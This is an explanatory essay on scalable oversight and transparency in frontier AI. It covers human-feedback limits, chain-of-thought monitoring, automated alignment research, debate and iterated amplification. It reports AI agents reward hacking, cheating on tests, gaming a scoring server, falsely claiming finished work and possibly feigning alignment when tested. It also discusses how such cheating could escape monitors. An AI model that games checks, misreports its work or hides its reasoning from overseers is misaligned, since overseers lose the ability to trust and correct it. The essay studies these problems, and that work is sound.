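# Scalable supervision and transparency as goals for frontier AI development

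## What scalable supervision, transparency and raw capability mean

Scalable supervision means judging and correcting an AI system in ways that stay reliable as the system outperforms its supervisors. Researchers usually call it "scalable oversight". A supervisor may be a person, another AI model or both together. Transparency is the degree to which people can find out what a system did, how it reached its result and what it would do in other situations. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, could treat either as a goal, but they mostly measure progress by raw capability, which is what a model can do.

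Suppose a software company asks a coding agent, an AI model that can edit files and run programs, to replace the part of its system that handles refunds. After an hour, the agent returns several thousand changed lines, a clear summary and a set of passing tests. An expert would need a week to review the change properly. If the code is correct, the agent was capable of the task, but the company still needs a way to tell whether it is correct. It can have the expert review the change and lose most of the time it saved, or it can accept the change because the tests pass and the summary reads well.

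There are already real cases like this. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relayed a report from the payments firm Stripe that Claude Fable 5 had carried out a migration across 50 million lines of code in a day, and that a team working by hand would have needed over two months. AI developers have the same difficulty with their own code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

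Capability needs a more exact definition because a model can have a skill and fail to use it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) calls a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a little extra training on good examples, gets it to perform well. If such a model does badly when simply asked to do the task, the paper calls it misaligned on that task. A faulty refund system could therefore come from missing or misapplied skill, and a reviewer who cannot follow the code cannot tell which.

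### How developers train frontier models

Training happens in stages. The first, pretraining, starts from a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network predicts the next fragment of text in a huge collection of writing and code, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make later predictions more accurate. Nobody writes down the rules the network ends up following, so its developer cannot look them up.

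A network fresh from pretraining knows a great deal but only continues text. To make an assistant or an agent out of it, developers use reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the procedure shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. A computer can supply the score when a maths problem has a known answer or a program has to pass tests. Where no such check exists, developers turn to people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. It gives each answer a number r, and in the usual version developers fit these numbers so that:

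P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two answers have the same r, the rater is equally likely to pick either, and if A's r is higher by 2, the rater picks A about 88% of the time. Developers then train the main model to produce answers with a high r. But r is an estimate of what raters prefer, so it tracks quality only as far as raters can recognise it.

Reasoning models also write a chain of thought, text they produce for themselves before they answer or act. On the refund task, it might include a plan, two abandoned attempts and a remark about a failing test. Reinforcement learning often scores only the final result, and then the score doesn't directly depend on whether a person can understand the written steps.

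Any score can have flaws, and a model can earn a high score by exploiting them without doing the intended task. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision or cover the mess with something it can't see through. Similarly, a coding agent can write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. The problem persists in recent models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

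### Where human feedback stops working

Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other alignment researchers, described the limit with a graph. As AI improves, models can take on harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. Leike expected human feedback to start failing around the point where the two lines cross. One example was a model that writes a whole codebase, which may contain many subtle bugs that people are not very good at finding.

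Suppose that, past the crossing point, a rater compares two versions of the refund code, one of which pays some customers twice. The rater misses the bug and chooses based on what they can see, such as a tidy layout, a confident summary or perhaps length. The reward model learns to favor those features, and reinforcement learning then trains the main model to produce more of them. The main model gets better at writing code that looks correct, while training does less to make the code actually correct. Hiring more raters would help if their mistakes were random, since random mistakes tend to cancel out, but it doesn't help when they all miss the same bug.

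*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates simple mistakes, which come from too little time, attention or care, from a limit that it regards as fundamental. It holds that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time. The simple mistakes can be fixed, but better pay and longer shifts don't address the fundamental limit. Some people hired to supply human judgement also now pass the work to chatbots.

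### Two definitions of scalable oversight

Researchers use "scalable supervision" for two overlapping problems. Amodei and colleagues describe one in which the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way of evaluating it, but cannot practically do so often. They call this "scalable supervision" in their abstract and "scalable oversight" in the body of the paper. For example, a cleaning robot's real objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting its work closely for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so training relies on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

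Amodei and colleagues suggest a formal version in which the agent sees its reward in only a small share of its attempts but is evaluated on all of them. This assumes a supervisor who is competent but short of time. One proposed experiment would reveal the reward in a random 10% of attempts and test whether the agent can learn nearly as fast as with full information.

Bowman and colleagues define the problem by the strength of the system, asking how people can supervise a model that may be better than they are at most of what a task requires. The difficulty comes from the capability gap, meaning how far the system exceeds its supervisor at the task, so the supervisor may be unable to judge the model's work even with unlimited time. Bowman and colleagues also want supervision to hold up when a model is deliberately misleading people, a possibility that a shortage of time alone does not raise.

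In the coding case, the 2016 definition fits a company whose engineers could review any one change in a week but receive fifty a day, while the 2022 definition fits a company whose agent used a method none of its engineers understands. Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume risks overwhelming human oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. That seems right for AI-written code in 2026, given what laboratory staff report about their own reading habits.

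A scalable supervision method has to cope with both limited human time and the capability gap between overseer and model, because solving one problem does not solve the other. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) supposes for argument's sake that people, with suitable help, could determine whether any single action of a very powerful model was acceptable. Doing so for every action would still cost too much. The increasingly popular remedy is to give the routine judging to a cheaper AI system, but that system is typically weaker than the one it oversees, which brings back the capability gap.

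### Readable reasoning, inspectable internals and open developers

Supervisors need something to go on, and the word "transparency" covers at least three different kinds of access.

One form of transparency is access to the model's reasoning in words. If the refund agent's chain of thought contains a plan to make the tests pass without fixing the fault, a person or another model can read it and raise an alarm. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can tell from the available evidence whether a model is doing something of concern. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors include staff of several AI companies, calls monitoring the chain of thought an unusual opportunity for safety, but warns that it is imperfect and may be fragile. A network can also solve problems internally without writing out its reasoning, and anyone who relies on the chain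 of thought alone will miss this.

Interpretability is the study of a network's internal computations in terms that people can understand and test. A network's parameters and the numbers it computes can all be copied and examined, but people can learn very little from reading billions of numbers. As of 2026, the field has a long way to go. Bodkin and colleagues do not expect even the engineers responsible for a model to explain the root causes of its behaviour, because the industry as a whole cannot.

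Transparency can also mean what a developer tells outsiders about its models, tests and incidents. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed that companies produce independently verified reports on how much serial reasoning their near-frontier models can do without writing it down. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released products. Verifiers might not need to see a model's design, since interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough.

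A company can do well on one kind of access and badly on another. For example, it can publish every parameter of a model without helping anyone understand why the model wrote a particular line. It can also hide a model's reasoning from everyone outside the company, even if that reasoning is perfectly legible. Claims that a system is "transparent" are hard to assess without knowing what kind of transparency is meant and for whom.

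A system is trustworthy for a given use when the evidence justifies relying on it for that use. People can trust a system for poor reasons or for none. When the company merges the refund code unread, it trusts the agent. The code may be flawless, but the company has little evidence of that. Bowman and colleagues set "justified confidence", rather than confidence alone, as the aim of supervision. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) goes further and treats effective oversight as a requirement for building trustworthy AI.

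### Measuring capability, and measuring supervisability

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), one of the more demanding tests of capability, measures how much real freelance work AI agents can do. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including animations, floor plans, product designs and data analyses. The projects took the professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its result with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it.

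In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published in November 2026, lists 41.3% for the model of that name, compared with 21.3% for the company's Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose sixteenfold in thirteen months, which is fast, though better software around the models accounts for part of the progress.

The index also shows how much a capability score depends on supervision. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, describes a brief that asked for renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to be rendered from was crude and malformed. Catching this required opening the project file and inspecting the geometry.

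The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models, which human evaluators had given a combined rate of 3.3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its absolute rates for models it had not seen before were all two to three times too high.

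Supervisability has no comparably established measure. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how far AI has automated their research, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of those figures measures whether staff understand the results. A direct test could give a person a fixed time to examine a system, with whatever tools are available, and then ask questions whose answers the testers already know. The questions might cover whether the agent altered any of the tests, which customers the new code treats differently, and what the agent will do if the payment service is down. The score would be the person's accuracy minus the accuracy of people who had not examined the system. It would need to be considered alongside the system's capability, because a system that does almost nothing is very easy to predict.

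Researchers have tried or proposed several relatives of this test:

- Planted flaws. Leike describes a randomised trial in which testers take a real answer, insert a subtle fault, and show evaluators either the original or the damaged version, with or without help from AI. The score is how often they find the fault. A member of the audience objected that evaluators might detect the tampering itself and miss the point of the exercise, and Leike agreed that ruling this out could be difficult.
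- Sandwiching. Non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts check the outcome afterwards. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) puts the measure, what counts is the gap between the results under non-expert and under expert supervision. In a simplified trial by Bowman and colleagues, people who questioned an unreliable chatbot beat the chatbot's own accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and their own unaided accuracy by up to 36. The trial had only ten participants, and the method works only where trustworthy experts exist.
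- Comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues would have independent auditors question a development team about its own work, much as in a thesis defence. If a fraction f of all projects would fail, the chance that n random audits catch at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With f at 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance; with f at 5%, it takes 90.

Each of these measures evaluates a supervisor and a system together, so the result can improve because the system became clearer or because the supervisor got better tools. Either improvement is enough for a company deciding whether to merge the refund code, but the difference matters a lot to a developer deciding what to build.

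### Five views and three questions

Developers and researchers disagree about how much weight scalable supervision and transparency deserve relative to capability. Some would raise capability first and expect better supervision to follow. Others would strengthen the supervisor, either with procedures that let weaker judges assess stronger systems or with oversight assistants, which are models trained to help people examine other models. Some would focus on keeping frontier models' reasoning readable as the models improve, while others want to build AI that is transparent by design. The most restrictive approach would hold capability back until supervision catches up.

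They disagree about whether supervision can keep up as the capability gap widens, and whether models become harder to interpret as they become more capable. They also disagree about whether supervisability can advance separately from capability and, if it can, how large the safety tax is, meaning the extra resources or lost performance that a developer accepts for a safer system.

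## The case for raising capability first

Some people who build frontier models expect more capable AI to lead to better supervision. They take supervision seriously but doubt that anyone can develop good tools for overseeing a kind of system that doesn't exist yet, and they think stronger models could do much of the work. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), makes a good part of this case but doesn't defend development at full speed.

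### Tools that came out of capability work

Pachocki argues from experience that progress on monitoring and on alignment (getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards) has been "very intertwined with general AI progress". One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was key to training the first AI assistants.

The other example is chain-of-thought monitoring, which nobody could practise before reasoning models existed. OpenAI saw its first convincing results with such models in mid-2023 and recognised the potential for monitoring at the same time. If training scores only the outcome and never the reasoning itself, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan when it reasons. Much of a reasoning model's added skill comes from this written reasoning, so a monitor can observe much of what makes the model more capable.

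Supervision research also needs capable systems to study. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues wrote that experiments on scalable oversight were hard to set up because no existing system broadly exceeded human abilities. They used sandwiching to imitate oversight of such a system.

But the history doesn't show that raising capability is enough to produce supervision. Human feedback helped to create models whose work raters can no longer judge reliably. Chain-of-thought monitoring depended on a decision about training. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, mainly so that nobody would press the company to train the reasoning to look good. A developer that did train the reasoning this way could have had the same capability without the monitoring tool. According to Pachocki, OpenAI can rely on that tool less as its models improve.

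### Models as alignment researchers

A more ambitious hope is that AI will do the supervision research. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. The podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023) describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it. If so, people could check far more research than they could produce.

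Leike, now at Anthropic, updated the argument in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. Aligning a superintelligence directly might be extremely difficult, since people could not follow what it was doing. But they only need to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. They could read its work because it would be working at their level and in their own field. And if people could have worked out how to align a superintelligence, so could the model.

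Leike concedes a large gap in the plan. Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success, and made little progress. Leike answers that researchers can already measure progress in several areas of alignment, and that models can make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and replicating the most interesting results. Even if people still had to make the hardest decisions, automating the engineering would free most of their time.

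Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tried this in April 2026 on a problem taken from scalable supervision. A weak model teaches a stronger one, much as people might have to supervise a system that outperforms them. The question is how much of the strong model's ability survives a poor teacher:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

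The best possible score is the one the strong model gets after training on correct answers. If that score is 80% and the teacher gets 60%, a method that brings the strong model to 75% has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

The teacher in the experiment had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The researchers then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and a vague starting direction. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to an outside server for scoring. After five days, or 800 hours of combined work, the agents had recovered 0.97 of the gap at a cost of about $18,000.

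The methods were mostly understandable. In one, which recovered 0.78, the agent estimated how reliable the weak teacher was on different kinds of examples, weighed the teacher's labels against the strong model's own leanings, and retrained the strong model on the corrected labels. According to the paper, understanding and verifying such ideas took the researchers far less time than coming up with them would have. This lends some support to Leike's claim about evaluation.

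The methods did not transfer equally well. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on code, while the runner-up worsened results on code. When the researchers tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, the improvement was half a point, within the noise. They suspect that their simple way of eliciting the model's judgements explains this, and they tested only one idea.

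The agents also cheated in ways that Wen and colleagues had not predicted. On maths, one skipped the teacher and always chose the most common answer, which was usually right. Others ran the code they were meant to judge, or changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to find the correct label. The researchers disqualified the cheats they found. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, which let them partly tune their methods to the test set, so the 0.97 result is probably somewhat too high.

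### Fixing ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), Claude had the more practical job of finding training methods to mitigate ten kinds of bad behaviour. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents could work for up to 48 hours.

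The researchers scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also threw out methods that significantly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

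| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately "knows" to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group drive its output | 60% |
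| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly held up in Petri, a tool that uses AI to stage tempting situations in multi-turn conversations and grade how a model behaves.

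Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

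Another trial comes closer to the plan of having each model help align its successor. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best data set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

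That is an impressive result for so little data, but the capability gap was tiny. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the paper's measure of capability, and the Opus version scored 158. The 65% also comes from the kind of Petri audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising for, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The experiment is decent evidence that a model can repair known faults in another model of similar capability. It is much weaker evidence that a model could repair a far more capable successor, or faults for which nobody has written a test.

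Anthropic already gives its models a large part in research. The company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In February the share was below 1%. The estimate covers more than alignment work and relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* pairs this measure with others of how agents are overseen and how computing power is allocated.

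Outside evidence also suggests that AI development is accelerating. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

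These numbers support the capability-first view by making it plausible that models could do a great deal of alignment research. They also weaken it, because the same models are speeding up the work that makes alignment research urgent. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability. An agent can try hundreds of fixes when each takes half an hour to test, but some failures may appear only when a model works for days, and each test of a fix would then take days.

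### Defence against other AI

Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and someone will eventually use a very capable agent to do harm. Such an agent might go well beyond what its operator wanted, and might bargain with, trick or blackmail people. Pachocki also mentions engineered pathogens. Defenders would then need powerful AI of their own to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent protections that don't exist yet.

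The argument has some merit, particularly in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, the company's defensive programme. A weaker model would presumably have left more of them for attackers to find. But people and organisations still had to patch the vulnerabilities, and patching had become the bottleneck, so a model that was even better at finding them would not, on its own, have made the systems safe much sooner.

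The argument also depends on the defending AI being aligned, as Pachocki says. A company that gives an agent wide access to power grids or hospital networks, so that it can react to attacks within seconds, has to know that the agent won't misuse that access. Defence may be a good reason to want capable AI soon, but it also calls for stricter supervision of that AI. Pachocki adds that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

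### Do developers need better supervision anyway?

Another argument is that developers who want broadly superhuman models will have to learn how to train AI on tasks too hard for people to supervise, which is currently very difficult. If they don't, the models' abilities will remain limited, and so will the danger from them. Following instructions faithfully when nobody can check the details is also hard to supervise, as is reporting honestly on what one did. Techniques that let developers train for superhuman skill should therefore help them train for obedience and honesty too.

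The refund agent's customer wants code that pays the right people, and would pay extra for an accurate account of what the agent changed. A developer that can only teach its agent to appear to do these things has a worse product. There is some evidence that developers respond to this incentive. According to *Alignment is not solved*, automated audits found Anthropic's models considerably better aligned in November 2025 than in May, and OpenAI's and Google's had also improved.

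But a model can become superhuman before its developer learns to supervise the hard tasks. Skills it learns on checkable problems may carry over to uncheckable ones, as a person's training in mathematics can help in other fields. Flawed feedback may also teach a skill well enough while leaving loopholes for the model to exploit. A model that can follow instructions in a new situation may still not follow them there. And much AI research consists of tasks that people can supervise at some expense, so developers might automate a good deal of it before they learn to supervise tasks that people can't check.

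Recent models seem to fit this objection fairly well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) collects figures from the companies' own reports. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Both models were commercially valuable despite this. Customers will punish failures they notice, but rare or well-hidden failures can take years to hurt sales, while a competitor's faster release hurts them at once. Developers do have an incentive to improve supervision, but it is probably not strong enough to guarantee better supervision in time.

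### Bengio's objection and the human check

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who now leads the nonprofit LawZero, objects to using today's AI models to build their successors. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he asked AI companies not to "use an untrusted AI system to design the next generation". Models can often detect when someone is testing them, so one that looks honest and aligned may only be pretending. Bengio would therefore require very strong evidence that a model is not deceptive before it designs another.

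The usual reply is that people will stay involved. Pachocki wants people to remain part of the improvement process and to build a documented safety case for each more capable system. Leike expects them to read the work a human-level AI researcher does. In Anthropic's experiments, people set the problem and the scoring, and either people or a monitoring model looked for cheating.

Whether this answers Bengio depends on what people have to check. In the weak-to-strong study, the outside server held the correct labels, so nobody had to trust an agent's opinion of its own method. People needed to build a sound test and notice when an agent was gaming it. They could do that, though not perfectly, with the supervision they already had, so the reply isn't circular in this case.

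Even so, part of the checking already depends on AI. In the ten-failure study, Chen and colleagues had models search the agents' records and written reasoning for cheating, and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases, and the agents ran on the same model. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that this caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal it in its reasoning. If a later model stopped doing so, the same check could find fewer cases even if the model cheated just as often.

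The difficulty is greater for questions with no known answers to check against. Someone must decide whether results on a deception benchmark are evidence of how a much stronger model will behave once it has real power, and how much confidence many such results justify. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that people make systematic errors in judging such questions, and that these errors could mislead them even if no model is deliberately sabotaging the research. As with the refund code, training on human approval would tend to leave the errors that reviewers miss. AI systems doing the research may also make strange mistakes that no person would think to look for.

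Errors shared between studies are a particular problem. Suppose ten studies each produce a reassuring result, and each result is twice as likely if the new model is safe as if it is pursuing a hidden goal. Starting from even odds, ten independent studies would reduce the chance of a hidden goal to 1 in 1,025. But if all ten rest on one shared assumption, so that they are either all right or all wrong, they provide no more evidence than a single study, and the chance is still 1 in 3. Copies of one model, trained on the same data, could easily share such an assumption. A human reviewer might then find nothing wrong with any of the ten papers and approve a dangerous system.

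Other sciences often recover from mistakes like this because later experiments expose them. Here, the deciding experiment might be deploying the model, and if the model turned out to be dangerous, the correction could come too late. For these questions, relying on people to check the results assumes much of what the research is meant to provide, which is a reliable way to judge work that people judge badly.

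Supporters of raising capability first can still hope to proceed gradually. Anthropic suggests that if agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked broadly, developers could use them to train better agents for fuzzier tasks. Each model would need to be only slightly stronger than the one before. That could work, but only if people can trust each step before taking the next. The first attempt to apply such a method to a production model gave no clear gain. People would also have to keep up with the volume of work, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude produces code faster than staff can read it.

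Pachocki's conclusion is much more cautious than "capability first" suggests. OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves AI because Pachocki sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but Pachocki does not think the field as a whole should greatly speed up such research. Companies should scale only as fast as their confidence in safety allows, and outside auditors, governments or international bodies should enforce the limits. Pachocki also thinks that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and that voluntary slowdowns should become common until developers share a safety standard.

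## The case for methods that let weaker supervisors judge stronger systems

Some researchers treat supervision as a research subject with its own theory and experiments, rather than waiting for stronger models to work out how people should supervise them. Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus founded in 2026, takes this view. Its founders call most of the AI companies' safety methods reactive, because the methods work but give little insight into when they will fail. Before anyone trains a superintelligence, the founders want reasons to expect good behaviour on long tasks that nobody can closely control.

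The approach relies on checking often being easier than doing, an idea Leike applied to alignment research. Suppose the refund agent's code pays some customers twice. Finding an order that triggers the fault might take hours, but a reviewer can then run that order and see two payments. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard example from computer science, a long logical formula with many true-or-false variables. Finding values that make the formula true can take an enormous search, while checking a given set of values is quick.

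But while one bad order is enough to prove that the code is faulty, no single order can prove that it is sound. Most of the methods below try to break the claim that a piece of work is sound into claims small enough for a weaker supervisor to check.

### Splitting the work into parts

In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, a person answers hard questions with the help of a model and then trains a better model on the results:

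1. The person splits a question into smaller ones and gives them to copies of the current model.
2. The person combines the copies' answers into an answer to the original question. It should be better than anything the person or the model could produce alone.
3. Developers train a new model to give such combined answers directly.
4. The person repeats the process with the new model, on harder questions.

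For the refund code, "Does every customer get the right amount?" might split into smaller questions such as "Which functions send money?" and "Can any of them run twice for one order?" If every question splits into four smaller ones, five levels of splitting produce 1,024 questions at the lowest level. Nobody has to read them all, because the model learned in earlier rounds to handle the lower levels itself. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls the splitting alone "factored cognition", in which a person divides a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time.

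Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, applies the same idea to evaluating work. Developers first train a model on a task that people can judge, such as listing every place where a program sends money. That model then helps people judge a harder task, such as rewriting the refund system. Their assisted judgements train a reward model for the harder task, and the resulting agent can help with the next one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) groups the two methods together because both break a hard evaluation into simpler problems that people can supervise and recombine.

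Small errors add up quickly, though. If a conclusion depends on 1,024 answers, and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. The whole can also fail even when each part works. For example, two functions may each pay a refund correctly, but together pay the same refund twice.

People can also judge a solution one step at a time. A reward based only on the final answer gives full marks to a maths solution in which two mistakes cancel out. With step-level reward, or process supervision, people mark each step as right or wrong, and a reward model learns to predict their marks. One way to score the whole solution is to multiply the predicted chances that each step is right. A solution with nine steps at 98% and one at 20% scores about 17%, even if its answer is correct. Hunter Lightman and colleagues tested step-level reward on mathematics in 2023.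 Overman and Bayati summarise the result as showing that supervising the steps can outperform supervising the outcome alone.

Supervising a model's individual steps requires steps that people can judge. If those steps are the model's private chain of thought, supervising them also creates pressure for the reasoning to look good, which OpenAI wanted to avoid with o1-preview.

### Debate

In debate, an opponent chooses which small question to examine, so most of the others can be skipped. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train models. Two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents learn by playing against copies of themselves.

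Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of 1,024 refunds. A says £51,300 and B says £51,260, and the judge has time for only one addition. Both accept that the running total starts at zero, so there must be a refund where they agree on the running total just before it and disagree just after it. To find it, the judge repeatedly asks both debaters for the running total halfway through the disputed stretch, keeping the second half if they agree there and the first half if they don't.

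| Halving | Running total after refund | A's figure | B's figure | Additions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | £25,700 | £25,700 | 512 |
| 2 | 768 | £38,540 | £38,500 | 256 |
| 3 | 640 | £32,090 | £32,090 | 128 |
| 4 | 704 | £35,310 | £35,270 | 64 |
| 5 | 672 | £33,660 | £33,660 | 32 |
| 6 | 688 | £34,480 | £34,480 | 16 |
| 7 | 696 | £34,890 | £34,890 | 8 |
| 8 | 700 | £35,120 | £35,120 | 4 |
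| 9 | 702 | £35,245 | £35,205 | 2 |
| 10 | 701 | £35,195 | £35,155 | 1 |

Only refund 701 is left. Both debaters accept £35,120 as the total before it, and the company's file lists the refund as £35. The judge adds the two, gets £35,155 and rules for B. If A had lied about other running totals, the dispute would have moved to a different refund, where A would again have had to defend a false sum. Narrowing a million refunds down to one would take 20 halvings.

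This works because B knows the correct running totals, or can compute them.

### What the theory promises

Computer scientists sort problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. A problem is in P if the number of steps needed to solve it grows polynomially with its size, for example with the square or the cube. It is in NP if a computer can check a "yes" answer that quickly when given the right evidence, such as values that make a logical formula true. PSPACE covers everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe it is much larger than NP.

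Irving and colleagues argued that a judge with polynomial time can settle only NP questions by judging answers directly, but can settle any PSPACE question by judging a debate between perfect players. The difference comes from the back-and-forth. In the notation of Lechner and colleagues, y is the correct answer to question x if:

there is a c₁ such that, for every c₂, there is a c₃ such that, for every c₄ … v(x, y, c₁, c₂, …, c₂ₙ) = true

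The c's are the debaters' arguments in order, and v is the judge's verdict. The proposer needs an opening argument that leaves a good answer to every reply, as a chess player with a forced win needs a move that works against every defence. Each extra exchange lets the judge settle harder problems, and debates whose length can grow polynomially with the size of the problem can settle any problem in PSPACE.

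Perfect play in a debate might need far more computation than any real model has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) addresses this with debates in which the side with the correct answer can expect the higher reward even when its computation is limited.

In November 2026, Lechner and colleagues raised a more basic objection. They doubt that AI's advantage over people will be mainly computational. No physically possible computer is likely to solve the worst cases of the hardest NP problems, let alone those of PSPACE. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, appears to do so, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. An AI system would then outperform its supervisor because it knows facts that the supervisor doesn't, and the PSPACE result doesn't address that.

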